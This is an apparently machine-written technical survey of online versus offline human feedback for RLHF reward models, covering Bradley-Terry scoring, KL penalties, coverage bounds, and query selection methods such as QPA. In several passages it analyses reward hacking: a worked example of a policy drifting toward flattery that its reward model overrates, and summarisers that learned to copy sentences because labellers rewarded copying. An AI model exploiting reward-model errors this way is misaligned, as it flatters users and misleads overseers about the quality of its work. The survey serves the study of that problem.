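# Online and Offline Human Feedback for Reward Models

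## How a reward model learns from human judgements, and what online and offline mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write down. A programmer can write a rule to score a game of chess, but not a summary of a news article or a backflip by a simulated robot, although most people can tell a good one from a bad one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that having people score everything a system does during training would be far too expensive, because the system may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. RLHF therefore uses a second model, the reward model, which learns to predict human judgements from a modest sample of them and then does most of the scoring in people's place.

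The system being trained is called the policy. It assigns probabilities to possible actions or, in a language model, to possible responses to a prompt. Language models are now the main application. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes the method as part of post-training, the stage that turns a model that only continues text into one that answers questions. Post-training also includes reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

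In RLHF, people can make all their judgements before the policy starts to change, or they can keep judging what it does as it changes. The reward model uses the same mathematics in both cases but is trained on different data.

### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues built their system from three processes that run at the same time. In the first, the policy acts, for instance by playing an Atari game, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains it to collect more of the reward that the reward model predicts. In the second, software picks pairs of one- to two-second clips from that play, and a person marks which clip is better, that the two are equally good, or that they can't be compared. In the third, the reward model is trained by supervised learning on all the comparisons collected so far.

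*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the loop to text. The policy begins as a copy of a pretrained language model. The reward model begins from the same language model, with a new final layer that outputs one number, the score, instead of a prediction of the next word. People pick the best of four responses to each prompt, rather than the better of two, so that the effort of reading the prompt is spread over more responses. The policy then trains on two million responses, while the summarisation tasks use at most about 60,000 human judgements, so the reward model does nearly all the scoring.

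Both groups asked people for comparisons rather than numerical scores. Ziegler and colleagues had found in early trials that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and that comparisons were almost as informative.

### From comparisons to scores

A comparison shows which of two things a person prefers, and the policy needs a number to maximise. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 as a model of paired contests. It gives each item a positive strength and sets the chance that an item wins equal to its share of the two strengths added together. With each strength written as the exponential of a score r, the formula becomes:

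P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B))

Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp r(A) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))). The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score would not change it. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds of each winning. For video clips, r(A) is the sum of the predicted rewards over the steps in the clip. To compare four responses, Ziegler and colleagues put the exponentials of all four scores in the denominator.

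Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible. The cross-entropy loss for one comparison is

loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

and training lowers its average over the dataset. Where a person calls two clips equal, Christiano and colleagues count the comparison as half a vote for each.

Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 1.5 and response B a score of 0.5. The exponentials are about 4.48 and 1.65, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 4.48 / 6.13, or 73%. The loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31, if the person picks A, and −log 0.27, about 1.31, if they pick B. The size of the loss's gradient with respect to the gap between the scores is one minus the probability that the model gave to the actual choice, which is 0.27 if the person picks A and 0.73 if they pick B. Query selection,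 the rule that decides which behaviour people see, therefore affects how far each judgement moves the reward model.

The formula is an idealisation. It implies that people almost never choose the worse option when the gap in scores is large, but real judges make mistakes at a fairly steady rate. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that one answer in ten is a coin toss, which lowers the 73% above to about 71% and caps every prediction at 95%. Giving each response a single score also rules out cycles, in which people tend to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) avoids that restriction by working directly with the probability of preference. Lambert considers the Bradley-Terry form a useful approximation that often works well, and most of the field uses it on that basis.

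### Optimising against the scores

With a reward model in hand, training could simply push the policy towards whatever scores highest. Most systems add a charge for moving away from the starting model. In the version of Ziegler and colleagues, a response y to a prompt x earns

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

where π is the current policy, ρ is the starting model and β sets the price. If the policy has made a response more probable than it was at the start, the logarithm is positive and the response loses some of its reward. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, which equals zero when the two are identical. The whole objective is then to maximise the expected score minus β times the KL divergence, and the charge is the KL penalty.

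The best policy under this objective weights each response by its starting probability times exp(r/β), so a smaller β makes it favour higher-scoring responses more strongly. Suppose the same two responses, A and B, score 1.5 and 0.5, and the starting model produces each half of the time. With β at 0.5, the best policy produces A 88% of the time. With β at 0.1, it produces A 99.995% of the time, nearly eliminating B because of a one-point gap that the reward model may have got wrong.

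Ziegler and colleagues give several reasons for the penalty. It preserves some variety in the responses, and in their style tasks it keeps the text coherent and on topic. It also keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text for which the reward model's scores are valid. The timing of human judgements matters for this last reason, because as a policy improves, it drifts away from the behaviour that people judged. This mismatch is called distribution shift.

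*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) penalizes the policy for its distance from a moving average of its own recent parameters instead of from the starting model. This limits how fast the policy changes more than how far it moves overall.

### Offline, batched and online feedback

Any of four parts of the loop can be out of date: the responses that people compare, the labels that record their judgements, the reward model and the policy.

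With offline feedback, people make all their judgements before anyone optimises the policy. In *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026), every response comes from the initial policy, written π₀, and the fitted reward model has no influence on the data. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the typical source of responses as a language model after supervised fine-tuning, which trains it on example answers, though stored responses can come from anywhere. Once fitted, the reward model stays fixed while the policy trains against it.

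In online feedback, the responses judged in round t come from the current policy π_t, which earlier judgements have already shaped, and the new judgements change both the reward model and the next policy. Zhang (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, likewise defines the online setting by the continuous collection of new preferences during training. In the online algorithm of Asghari and colleagues, the policy writes sixteen responses to each of 64 prompts, and a simulated judge chooses between two of the sixteen, drawn at random. The algorithm then makes small updates to the reward model and the policy before the judge sees the next batch.

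In each round of batched feedback, people judge a large set of responses from the latest policy, developers refit the reward model, and the policy trains against it until the next round. Asghari and colleagues call this "periodic" RLHF. In their version, each round fits a new reward model to all the comparisons to date and trains the policy again from its starting point. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* uses the term "iterative RLHF" and explains that because updating a large language model is expensive, it makes sense to update rarely and on many comparisons at once.

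| Practice | Responses people compare | Human labels | Reward model | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline feedback | Fixed, from the starting model or another source | All in place before optimisation | Fitted once, then frozen | Changes throughout |
| Batched feedback | New in each round, from the latest policy | New in each round | Refitted each round, fixed in between | Changes within each round |
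| Online feedback | New throughout, from the current policy | New throughout | Changes throughout | Changes throughout |

The difference between online and offline feedback is a matter of degree. Feedback collected in a single batch is offline, and feedback collected in very small batches is close to online. The "online data collection" of Ziegler and colleagues falls in between, because labellers judged fresh samples throughout training, but the reward model was retrained 19 times and did not change between retrainings. Their offline case uses the same schedule, except that all labels are collected before the policy's first update.

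### Two uses of the word "online"

The policy changes in every row of the table, which causes much of the confusion in the literature. Even under offline feedback, a reinforcement learning algorithm normally has the policy write new responses at each step, and the frozen reward model scores them. Many language-model papers call this online because the responses are new, although no person has judged them.

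The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), for example, uses the heading "Online Reinforcement Learning" for a stage in which the policy samples eight responses to each query and a trained reward model scores them. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) state explicitly that their online and offline methods start from the same set of human comparisons. The online method uses these comparisons to train a model that scores fresh responses, while the offline method trains the policy directly on the stored pairs. Both methods therefore rely on offline feedback as the table defines it.

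Christiano and colleagues, Ziegler and colleagues and Zhang use "online" for new judgements on the policy's current behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (Sun, 2023) combines both senses of the word. Sun says that people would ideally respond to everything the model writes, but this is usually too expensive, so developers use a stored dataset instead. Standard RLHF therefore learns a reward function from offline data and then trains the policy online against it.

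Gao, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, acknowledge that "online" and "offline" "lack a unified definition" in this field. They report that some researchers class RLHF with a fixed reward model as offline, arguing that a static scorer cannot stand in for the real source of judgement. For simplicity, they instead treat the reward model's output as real-time feedback. Either definition works within one paper, but using different definitions makes papers hard to compare. Two studies can both conclude that online training beats offline training even though one varied the human labels and the other varied only the responses. Feedback is online if people have judged anything new since the policy began to change, and offline otherwise, even if the responses are recent.

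The terms "on-policy" and "off-policy" are separate from "online" and "offline" and describe only where responses come from. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, call learning on-policy when it uses samples from the current policy and off-policy when the samples come from anywhere else. Training against a frozen reward model is therefore usually on-policy learning from offline feedback. Gao and colleagues count samples from the model's starting version as off-policy once training has changed the model. Lambert notes that the literature on preference training often uses the terms more loosely and counts such samples as on-policy, so the same stored dataset can be called either.

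Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, using the starting model as the reference point. DPO usually runs on stored comparisons, but Gao and colleagues point out that it also works online if an evaluator can judge new responses as they appear.

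AI feedback replaces the human judge with a language model. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes an online form in which the current policy writes two responses at each step and a language model picks the better one, producing new labels without human judgement.

### The positions and the disputed questions

Supporters of online feedback argue that people should judge the behaviour that the reward model currently has to score. Supporters of offline feedback argue that one good set of judgements is cheaper and far simpler to work with, while those who prefer batches argue that a few rounds may provide most of the benefit of continual judgement at a bearable cost. The disagreement comes down to four questions: whether a reward model trained once fails as the policy changes; whether the gains of online training come from new judgements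 or only from new responses; whether judgements of the most recent behaviour are the most informative; and whether continued feedback corrects a model or trains it to produce responses its judges like.

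## The case for judging the model's most recent behaviour

Much of the research on query selection looked for the comparisons that would teach the reward model most, whether or not they showed the policy's current behaviour. The claim that people should judge what the policy does now therefore needs defending, even though it may sound obvious.

### Two senses of "informative"

A comparison can be informative because the answer reduces uncertainty about the reward function as a whole. To find such comparisons, researchers often train several reward models on the same judgements, each from a different random start, and show people the pairs on which the models' predictions differ most. Christiano and colleagues chose clips this way in 2017. Other methods estimate the mutual information between the answer and the reward function, which is how much the answer should narrow down the possible reward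 functions.

A comparison can also be informative because the answer improves the policy's next step. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which the ICLR conference published in 2024, illustrate the difference with a robot that is trying to pick up blocks. The person choosing the queries looks for gaps in the reward model and asks the overseer about behaviour that could harm people. The answer fills a gap, but the robot is no better at grasping. (Nobody would want the robot to learn about harm last, so the example also hints at what a narrow focus on the next step could cost.)

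Earlier experiments had found that elaborate rules for selecting pairs often did little better than picking them at random. Hu and colleagues suggest that this is because the rules improve the reward model on responses the policy does not produce.

*OPRIDE* (2026), which proposes a way of choosing queries from a fixed dataset, makes a similar criticism of disagreement-based selection. It instead seeks information about the optimal policy, which may behave quite unlike the current one. A comparison that helps to find the optimal policy may therefore concern behaviour that the current policy never shows. The argument for recency depends on the stronger claim that the most useful comparisons are those of the current policy's own behaviour.

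### Reward errors count where the policy goes

The first premise comes from the way reinforcement learning updates a policy. Most RLHF systems follow the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises the expected reward fastest. For one prompt x it is

∇J = E_policy[ A(y) ∇log π(y|x) ]

where the average runs over responses y that the policy itself writes. A(y), the advantage, is the amount by which a response's reward exceeds the policy's average for that prompt. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start their analysis of distribution shift from this formula.

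Now let e(y) be the reward model's error on a response, the learned score minus the true one. Replacing the true reward with the learned one changes the gradient by

E_policy[ e(y) ∇log π(y|x) ]

The policy gradient weights each reward error by the probability that the policy gives to the response, so an error on a response that the policy never generates has no effect. An error that is the same for every response also has no effect, because the average of ∇log π under the policy is zero. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, reward errors change the gradient by at most the square root of E_policy[e²] times a factor that depends only on the policy. The reward model should therefore have a low mean squared error on the policy's own responses.

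This holds exactly for a single update. But a policy may go through thousands of updates between rounds of judgements, and errors on responses that are rare at the start of a round can matter a great deal by its end.

### From old data to new behaviour

The second premise concerns what developers can know about that error. They can measure how well a reward model predicts judgements on the kind of data it was trained on, which gives them some idea of E_data[e²]. To carry the measurement over to the policy, write each of the policy's probabilities as the data's probability times the ratio of the two. If no ratio exceeds C, then

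E_policy[error²] ≤ C × E_data[error²]

C is the coverage coefficient. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) define it as the largest ratio, over all prompts and responses, between the probability the policy gives a response and the probability the data source gave it. The global version must hold for every policy, while the local version must hold only for policies within a set KL divergence of the starting model. The local version is the natural one for RLHF because the KL penalty keeps the policy fairly close to the starting model. However, Song and colleagues point out that C can still grow exponentially even when the KL divergence is limited.

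Suppose a model answers questions in three ways, and its reward model scores two of them almost correctly and the third very inaccurately.

| Response type | Probability, base policy | Probability, tuned policy | Ratio | Squared reward error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rambling | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Accurate | 0.29 | 0.35 | 1.21 | 0.01 |
| Padded with flattery | 0.01 | 0.60 | 60 | 4 |

On the base policy's responses, the mean squared error is 0.70 × 0.01 + 0.29 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 4, or about 0.05. A developer who tested the reward model on these responses would be satisfied. On the tuned policy's responses, its mean squared error is 2.40, about 48 times as large, though none of its scores has changed. The coverage coefficient is 60, so the upper bound on this error is 2.99, which is fairly tight in this case. The KL divergence between the two policies is only about 2.4 nats.

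The reward model's errors also distort the gradient. Suppose that it overestimates flattery by 2 points and the other two response types by 0.1 each, and that the policy has one adjustable parameter per response type, with each type's share proportional to the exponential of its parameter. The error in the gradient for flattery's parameter is then the probability of flattery times the gap between flattery's error and the average error under the policy. This is 0.019 for the base policy and 0.456 for the tuned one. The first figure is small, but repeated small pushes like it are how a policy gets from 1% flattery to 60%.

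Suppose developers drew 1,000 random pairs of responses for people to judge. In pairs from the base policy, about 20 would set flattery against something else, and only six of those would set it against an accurate answer. In pairs from the tuned policy, 480 would set flattery against something else, 420 of them against an accurate answer. If the true rate at which people choose the flattering response is near a half, an estimate of it has a standard error of about 11 percentage points with 20 judgements and about two points with 480. Fresh pairs are therefore much more informative here, in the second sense of "informative".

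Judging only the tuned policy's responses also has drawbacks. About 360 of its pairs would compare one flattering response with another, which gives little information about whether flattery is good. Comparisons of rambling with accurate answers would fall from 406 to 35. If the corrected policy then moved back towards its earlier behaviour, these judgements would cover that behaviour poorly, with a coefficient of 14.

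Keeping the old comparisons and adding new ones solves most of this problem. If a share α of the responses in a dataset comes from the current policy, every response is at least α times as likely in the data as under the policy, so C is at most 1/α. An equal mixture of the two sources in the table has a coefficient below 2 for either policy. With only 10% fresh responses, the coefficient for the tuned policy would fall from 60 to about 9. The coverage argument therefore supports collecting some judgements on current behaviour, but does not by itself require all judgements to be recent.

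### How far the coverage argument carries

The largest probability ratio, taken literally, is a very poor measure for language models. If tuning makes each token of a 100-token response 20% more probable, the probability of the whole response rises by a factor of about 83 million. A reward model's error is unlikely to grow that much, because the model generalises, so a judgement about one flattering answer affects its scores for others.

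*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses a milder definition of coverage. It describes each response by a list of features and measures how well the variation in the sampled responses covers the variation in responses from the target policy, which is the best policy under the KL penalty. The resulting coefficient is never larger than the greatest probability ratio and may be far smaller.

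Their main result concerns how coverage changes during training in an online form of DPO, where each batch of pairs comes from the latest policy. If the batch is large enough, the update moves the policy into a region around the target where coverage is better, so the next batch is more informative and the next update more accurate. The number of comparisons this process needs to reach an error of ε in the learned policy is proportional to C × log(1/ε). They also prove that any method restricted to pairs from the starting policy needs a number proportional to C/ε² in the worst case. With ε at 0.01, the factors multiplying C are about 4.6 and 10,000, ignoring constants.

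This is the strongest theoretical support for recency, but it assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, that the judge reports them faithfully, and that the target policy lies within a simple class that the learner can represent. Real judges and language models do not fully meet any of these conditions. The first batch must also come from the starting policy and already contain about C samples. Kim and colleagues cite earlier proofs that any learner, online or offline, needs roughly that many if the starting policy hardly ever produces the best response. Fresh judgements speed up progress once the policy has begun to show good behaviour, but they do little to make that behaviour appear.

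Another question is whether people need to judge new responses. A reward model can be wrong about new behaviour because it has seen too few examples of it, or because it is too simple to fit human preferences everywhere, so training makes it accurate where the data is dense at the expense of accuracy elsewhere. Ackermann and colleagues base their argument on the second reason. They show that when a reward model has limited capacity, the parameters that best fit judgements on the starting model's responses are generally not the ones that best fit judgements on the current policy's responses. The gradient estimate therefore stays wrong even with unlimited judgements on the starting model's responses.

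They then propose to correct the error without new labels, by retraining the reward model with each comparison weighted by how much more likely that pair of responses has become under the tuned policy. This is possible because the probability of each stored response is known under both policies. In the example above, a comparison of flattery with an accurate answer would count about 72 times. The six such comparisons in a thousand would then weigh about as much as the 420 that the tuned policy would have produced. But they would still be only six human judgements, and a careless one would also count about 72 times.

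Ackermann and colleagues had to greatly reduce the differences between weights to control such noise. In their language experiments they raised each weight to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into about 1.01. With a larger reward model standing in for human judges, they trained a small language model to summarise and measured how often its summaries beat reference summaries. Standard training reached 59.6%. Retraining the reward model once with the weights raised this to 68.6%, and retraining it twice raised it to 71.7%. However, their method also measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the starting one, and that change alone reached 67.5% with the original reward model. These results come from a single random seed, but they suggest that the original reward model could still give useful guidance some way beyond the region where the penalty had kept the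 policy.

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes another fix, which adapts a reward model trained on older preferences to the latest policy's responses throughout training. The policy learned faster and did better on the true reward. Distribution shift is therefore a reason to update the reward model, and collecting new human judgements is the most direct way to do so, but there are alternatives.

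### Query-policy misalignment

Hu and colleagues test the value of recent behaviour more directly, in simulated control tasks. They start from PEBBLE, a 2021 method by Lee, Smith and Abbeel. PEBBLE is off-policy, meaning that it stores the policy's past experience in a replay buffer and keeps learning from it, which saves a great deal of simulation. Its comparisons also come from this stored experience, so a judge may see old clips of behaviour that the policy would no longer produce. Hu and colleagues call this query-policy misalignment.

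In the demonstration, a point must travel across a plane from (1, 1) to (10, 10), moving at most one unit along each axis per step. A scripted judge compares five-step segments by their distance from the goal and answers eight queries in all, one at a time. The first pair is random. After that, one version of PEBBLE keeps choosing at random from stored experience, a second chooses the pairs on which its reward models disagree most, and a third chooses from the segments the policy has just produced. The first two mostly picked segments from places the current policy did not visit, and the third learned markedly faster than either.

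The reward function that the third version learned differed from the true reward, the negative distance to the goal, and punished detours more strictly. It may have been a poor estimate of the true reward across the whole plane, yet it guided the policy better, which illustrates the distinction between the two senses of "informative".

The full Query-Policy Alignment (QPA) method draws comparisons at random from a short buffer of recent behaviour. The buffer holds the 10 most recent trajectories for the six locomotion tasks, in which simulated bodies walk, run or stand, and 30 or 60 for three tasks with a robot arm. PEBBLE's query buffer holds 100 trajectories and also discards the oldest first, so the contrast is mostly between very recent and fairly recent behaviour, rather than between new behaviour and everything on record.

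In all nine tasks, the judge was a script that always preferred the segment with the higher true reward. SURF, the other comparison method, extends PEBBLE by using the reward model to label more pairs. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the final results over five runs. Locomotion scores are total rewards, and robot-arm scores are percentages of successful attempts. The last column shows results from training on the true reward.

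| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 100 | 389 ± 163 | 611 ± 171 | 803 ± 133 | 949 |
| Walker, run | 100 | 234 ± 147 | 400 ± 144 | 468 ± 153 | 832 |
| Cheetah, run | 100 | 521 ± 162 | 462 ± 168 | 653 ± 109 | 812 |
| Quadruped, walk | 1,000 | 491 ± 301 | 458 ± 169 | 670 ± 302 | 925 |
| Quadruped, run | 1,000 | 410 ± 114 | 431 ± 94 | 496 ± 139 | 660 |
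| Humanoid, stand | 10,000 | 385 ± 124 | 333 ± 166 | 467 ± 32 | 503 |
| Unlock door | 2,000 | 74% ± 38 | 51% ± 38 | 80% ± 38 | 100% |
| Open drawer | 3,000 | 58% ± 41 | 47% ± 43 | 65% ± 43 | 92% |
| Open door | 3,000 | 80% ± 40 | 50% ± 42 | 84% ± 15 | 100% |

QPA has the highest mean of the three preference-based methods in every row. Many of the gaps are small compared with the spread between runs, especially for the robot arm, so this consistency is more persuasive than any single row. QPA's lead also tends to be largest when judgements are scarce. On the walking task, it scored 672 with 60 comparisons, while PEBBLE scored 571 with 150.

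Recency does not account for all of this gain, because QPA changes several things at once. It draws half of the policy's training experience from the recent buffer, a technique Hu and colleagues call hybrid experience replay. It also makes 20 shorter pairs from each judged pair to train the reward model. Finally, it picks queries at random, whereas PEBBLE and SURF pick them by disagreement, so the headline comparison does not separate the effect of the clips' age from the effect of the selection rule.

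When Hu and colleagues added the components to PEBBLE one by one, recent queries helped. They describe the combination of recent queries and hybrid replay as indispensable, while the shorter pairs usually helped but not always. In certain tasks, hybrid replay alone helped slightly, without changing what the judge saw. The cleanest evidence for recent judgements is a separate test on three of the locomotion tasks that changed only the query selection. The current policy gave low probability to the segments that PEBBLE selected. Selecting recent segments instead substantially raised both that probability and performance.

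QPA did worse on the locomotion tasks when 20% or 50% of the queries came from the entire replay buffer and the rest from the recent one. The results are published as learning curves without final figures, so the size of the loss is hard to state. This loss need not contradict the coverage bound, under which a half-recent dataset is at most a factor of two from ideal, because the bound concerns the mixture of data, not the number of judgements people can provide. With only 100 comparisons, using 50 of them on old behaviour may hurt even if coverage remains good.

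A buffer can also be too small. Hu and colleagues tried buffers of 5, 10 and 50 trajectories and found that smaller ones generally worked well, while 50 brought no improvement on the running quadruped. Shrinking the buffer below 10 did not always help either. They suggest that clips from a very small buffer are too similar for comparisons between them to be very informative.

A smaller trial on the running cheetah used 100 judgements from two people, who could skip pairs they found hard to compare. QPA again learned faster than PEBBLE. The trial also exposed a weakness in the scripted judge, which compared only forward speed and so ranked a cheetah lying down but still sliding forward above one standing still. Cheetahs trained on the script's judgements sometimes rolled over, while those trained on the human judgements ran more naturally.

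### The error bound behind the method

Hu and colleagues support their method with a short proof. An off-policy system of this kind learns a value function, which estimates the total future reward that follows from an action, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. Suppose that, averaged over the current policy's behaviour, the learned reward is within ε of the true reward and the system's estimate of the value function is within α of the value that the learned reward implies. Then the estimate lies, on average, within

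ε / (1 − γ) + α

of the true value. The first term adds up the reward error at every future step: ε now, γε at the next step, γ²ε after that, and so on. Their experiments set γ to 0.99, so an average reward error of 0.01 per step can become an error of 1 in the value. Recent queries aim to reduce ε, and hybrid replay aims to reduce α.

The bound is appealing because it does not include errors outside the current policy's behaviour. However, its derivation assumes that the distribution of behaviour stays the same from one step to the next, and Hu and colleagues offer the bound as intuition, not as a tight result. The bound also covers only how well the system evaluates its current policy. Improving the policy requires comparing its usual actions with nearby ones it seldom takes, and the bound gives no guarantee about those.

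The experiments don't compare online with offline feedback, because PEBBLE, SURF and QPA all collect judgements during training. The results show that among such methods, those that collect judgements on newer behaviour do better. It is reasonable to infer that judgements made entirely before training would do worse still, but these experiments don't test that. Christiano and colleagues had tested it more directly in 2017, with labels gathered only at the start. Hu and colleagues note that the misalignment does not arise in on-policy methods, which take their queries from current behaviour. Language models also differ greatly from walking robots, and someone judging a language model reads a whole response instead of watching a two-second clip.

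### Later tests of the method

Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) make the most direct challenge in *PB²*. They agree that PEBBLE collects feedback on outdated behaviour, but argue that QPA relies too heavily on recent behaviour. If the policy settles early on a mediocre route, all its recent clips show that route, and the judge never sees a better one.

In their own navigation task, with a goal in the top right corner, QPA did worse than PEBBLE when judgements were very scarce. Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better. With four comparisons QPA averaged −406 and PEBBLE −324, and with eight they averaged −235 and −196. With ten comparisons QPA did better, averaging −112 to PEBBLE's −165. A maze task showed the same pattern, with QPA behind at 12 comparisons and ahead at 16 and 20. Each figure averages only five runs, and QPA's results at the smallest budgets varied enormously, as one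 would expect if they depend on whether the first few clips happen to point the right way. Still, Hu and colleagues had found recent queries very helpful with the same budget of eight comparisons in a very similar task.

On the locomotion tasks, Driss and colleagues found that QPA matched their own method, which trains three policies and rewards them for behaving differently, as long as the simulated judge was perfect. QPA did worse than their method when the judge answered at random whenever two clips were close in quality. On the walking task, with clips counted as close if their rewards differed by less than 10%, their method scored about 750, QPA about 400 and PEBBLE about 350. Recent clips from one policy tend to look alike, and people are unreliable at telling similar things apart, so tests with a perfect simulated judge don't reveal this weakness.

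QPA still slightly outperformed PEBBLE in that noisy test, so the objection is to taking queries from a single policy's recent behaviour, and older clips were no better. Other successors are designed to increase contrast in different ways. In *DAPPER* (2025), each comparison pairs the current policy's behaviour with that of an earlier policy, favouring earlier policies whose behaviour is easy to tell from the current one's. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) describes Proximal Policy Exploration, which sends the policy into rarely sampled regions close to its present behaviour and balances queries inside and outside its usual range.

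## The case for collecting judgements in advance

Collecting judgements continuously means coordinating people, a reward model and a policy throughout training. Ziegler and colleagues ran such a system in 2019 and considered it necessary for their best summaries, but for practical reasons they planned to work differently in future. Other arguments for collecting judgements in advance concern safety, the guarantees that a fixed dataset can support, and the recorded behaviour that people could judge without a new training run.

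### Software, debugging and label quality

Data gathering, reward-model training and policy training ran as one distributed system, and a bug in any part broke the whole run. The system kept at least 1,000 requests waiting with the labelling company, Scale AI, and paused the policy's training whenever labels fell behind schedule. All this slowed software development.

Debugging was also hard because the researchers could not easily work on one component while the others kept changing. To find a fault, they often had to switch briefly to offline work, such as training a reward model alone.

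The third problem was label quality. Scale AI had to do significant work before its quality checks could keep up with live training. Even then, quality declined over long periods, often unnoticed until the run had ended. By the time Scale identified a poor worker, the reward model might already have trained on that worker's answers. Honest disagreement also made poor work harder to spot. When choosing among four responses, the researchers agreed with one another only about 60% of the time. They agreed with Scale's labellers on 46% of choices between summaries of Reddit posts and 38% of choices about sentiment, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

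One fault went undetected. The final models copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles, yet labellers preferred their summaries to human-written ones in 96% and 84% of cases, respectively. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers mainly checked for copying, which is a quick way to confirm that a summary is accurate. They say they failed to catch this because online collection made quality control difficult.

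With offline feedback, developers can audit the labels, discard a careless worker's answers and refit the reward model before the policy trains on its scores. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (Weng, He and Zhou, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to audit. In its error bounds for both online and offline training, a corrupted share of labels adds an error that more labels do not reduce.

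An early audit might still have missed the labellers' preference for copying, which became conspicuous only after the policy had learned to copy. Over training, the share of summaries that opened with the source's first three words rose from 1.3% to 28.3% for Reddit posts and from 10.4% to 77.6% for news articles.

Stored comparisons also make experiments easier to repeat. Researchers can train ten reward models on the same labels and change one setting at a time. In online collection, changing a setting changes the policy, and so the questions people see, which means each variant needs its own labels. Ziegler and colleagues found that training runs varied considerably, but thought repeating many of them with human labellers was too expensive.

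Public data lets other groups do research with judgements they didn't collect. Weng and colleagues, who study labels altered by error or to protect the judges' privacy, ran one of their tests on PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of preferences between language-model responses. Ziegler and colleagues also released some of their labels, with code that handles only the offline case. The code uses a model with 124 million parameters, but the labels came from runs with a 774-million-parameter model, so anyone who combines them trains a small model on judgements of a larger model's responses.

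Supporters of online feedback object that a reused public dataset records responses from whatever models its makers had, and the gap between those responses and a new policy's grows as models change. A method that performs best on stored comparisons may not do so when its own policy writes the responses. The engineering difficulties of online collection, by contrast, should shrink with experience. Ziegler and colleagues themselves proposed moving to batches rather than returning to purely offline collection.

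### Judging harmful behaviour before it happens

If people judge only what a system has just done, they can mark a harmful act as bad only after the system has committed it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) calls such feedback "only reactive". In a simulator this hardly matters, because the programmer can restart the program. But there are emails a personal assistant should never write, and a robot may injure someone the first time it makes a mistake.

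Leike and colleagues therefore recommend off-policy feedback, meaning judgements of behaviour that the system has not produced. A user can warn of a pitfall in advance, or a learned model of the environment can generate hypothetical scenes for the user to judge. A system that simulates actions before choosing one can then reject a harmful action without trying it, provided the reward model scores that action correctly. They caution that generated scenes may lack important details or make no sense to people, because the generator has never observed such situations. Descriptions in ordinary language may work better, much as people learn about disasters from stories.

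Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, turned the idea into a method called ReQueST. A model of the environment first learns from recorded exploration. The software then composes imaginary trajectories, a user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and the reward model trains on the labels. This repeats until the user is satisfied, and only then does an agent act, using both models to plan. Each imaginary trajectory τ maximises

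J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where p(τ) is the trajectory's probability under the environment model and λ sets the weight on realism. J takes four forms in turn:

- disagreement among several reward models, to find behaviour whose score is uncertain;
- high predicted reward, to find bad behaviour that the reward model overrates;
- low predicted reward, to bring up unsafe behaviour;
- distance from the trajectories the user has already labelled, to add variety.

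In a navigation test, the agent trained in the corner that held the goal and then had to start from the opposite corner, with a trap in the way. The ReQueST reward model recognised every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. Reddy and colleagues also tried asking for feedback on real behaviour in the training environment, either from random actions or from a policy that maximised the current learned reward. The second version is close to online feedback. Neither version taught the reward model about any unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

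The result illustrates the argument clearly, but the test favoured it. Reddy and colleagues deliberately put the trap where the training policy would seldom go, and they used a program to simulate the user. The environment model also learned from random exploration, which can itself be unsafe. They reply that the same model can serve many later tasks, so the exploration need not be repeated for each one, and that safe demonstrations could replace it.

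*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested this with real people. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring a three-dimensional arena while trying not to fall off its edge. The environment model learned from their recordings. Contractors then spent ten hours drawing reward curves for 700 imaginary clips. Of these, 500 came from random actions, and the software had optimised the other 200 for high or low predicted reward.

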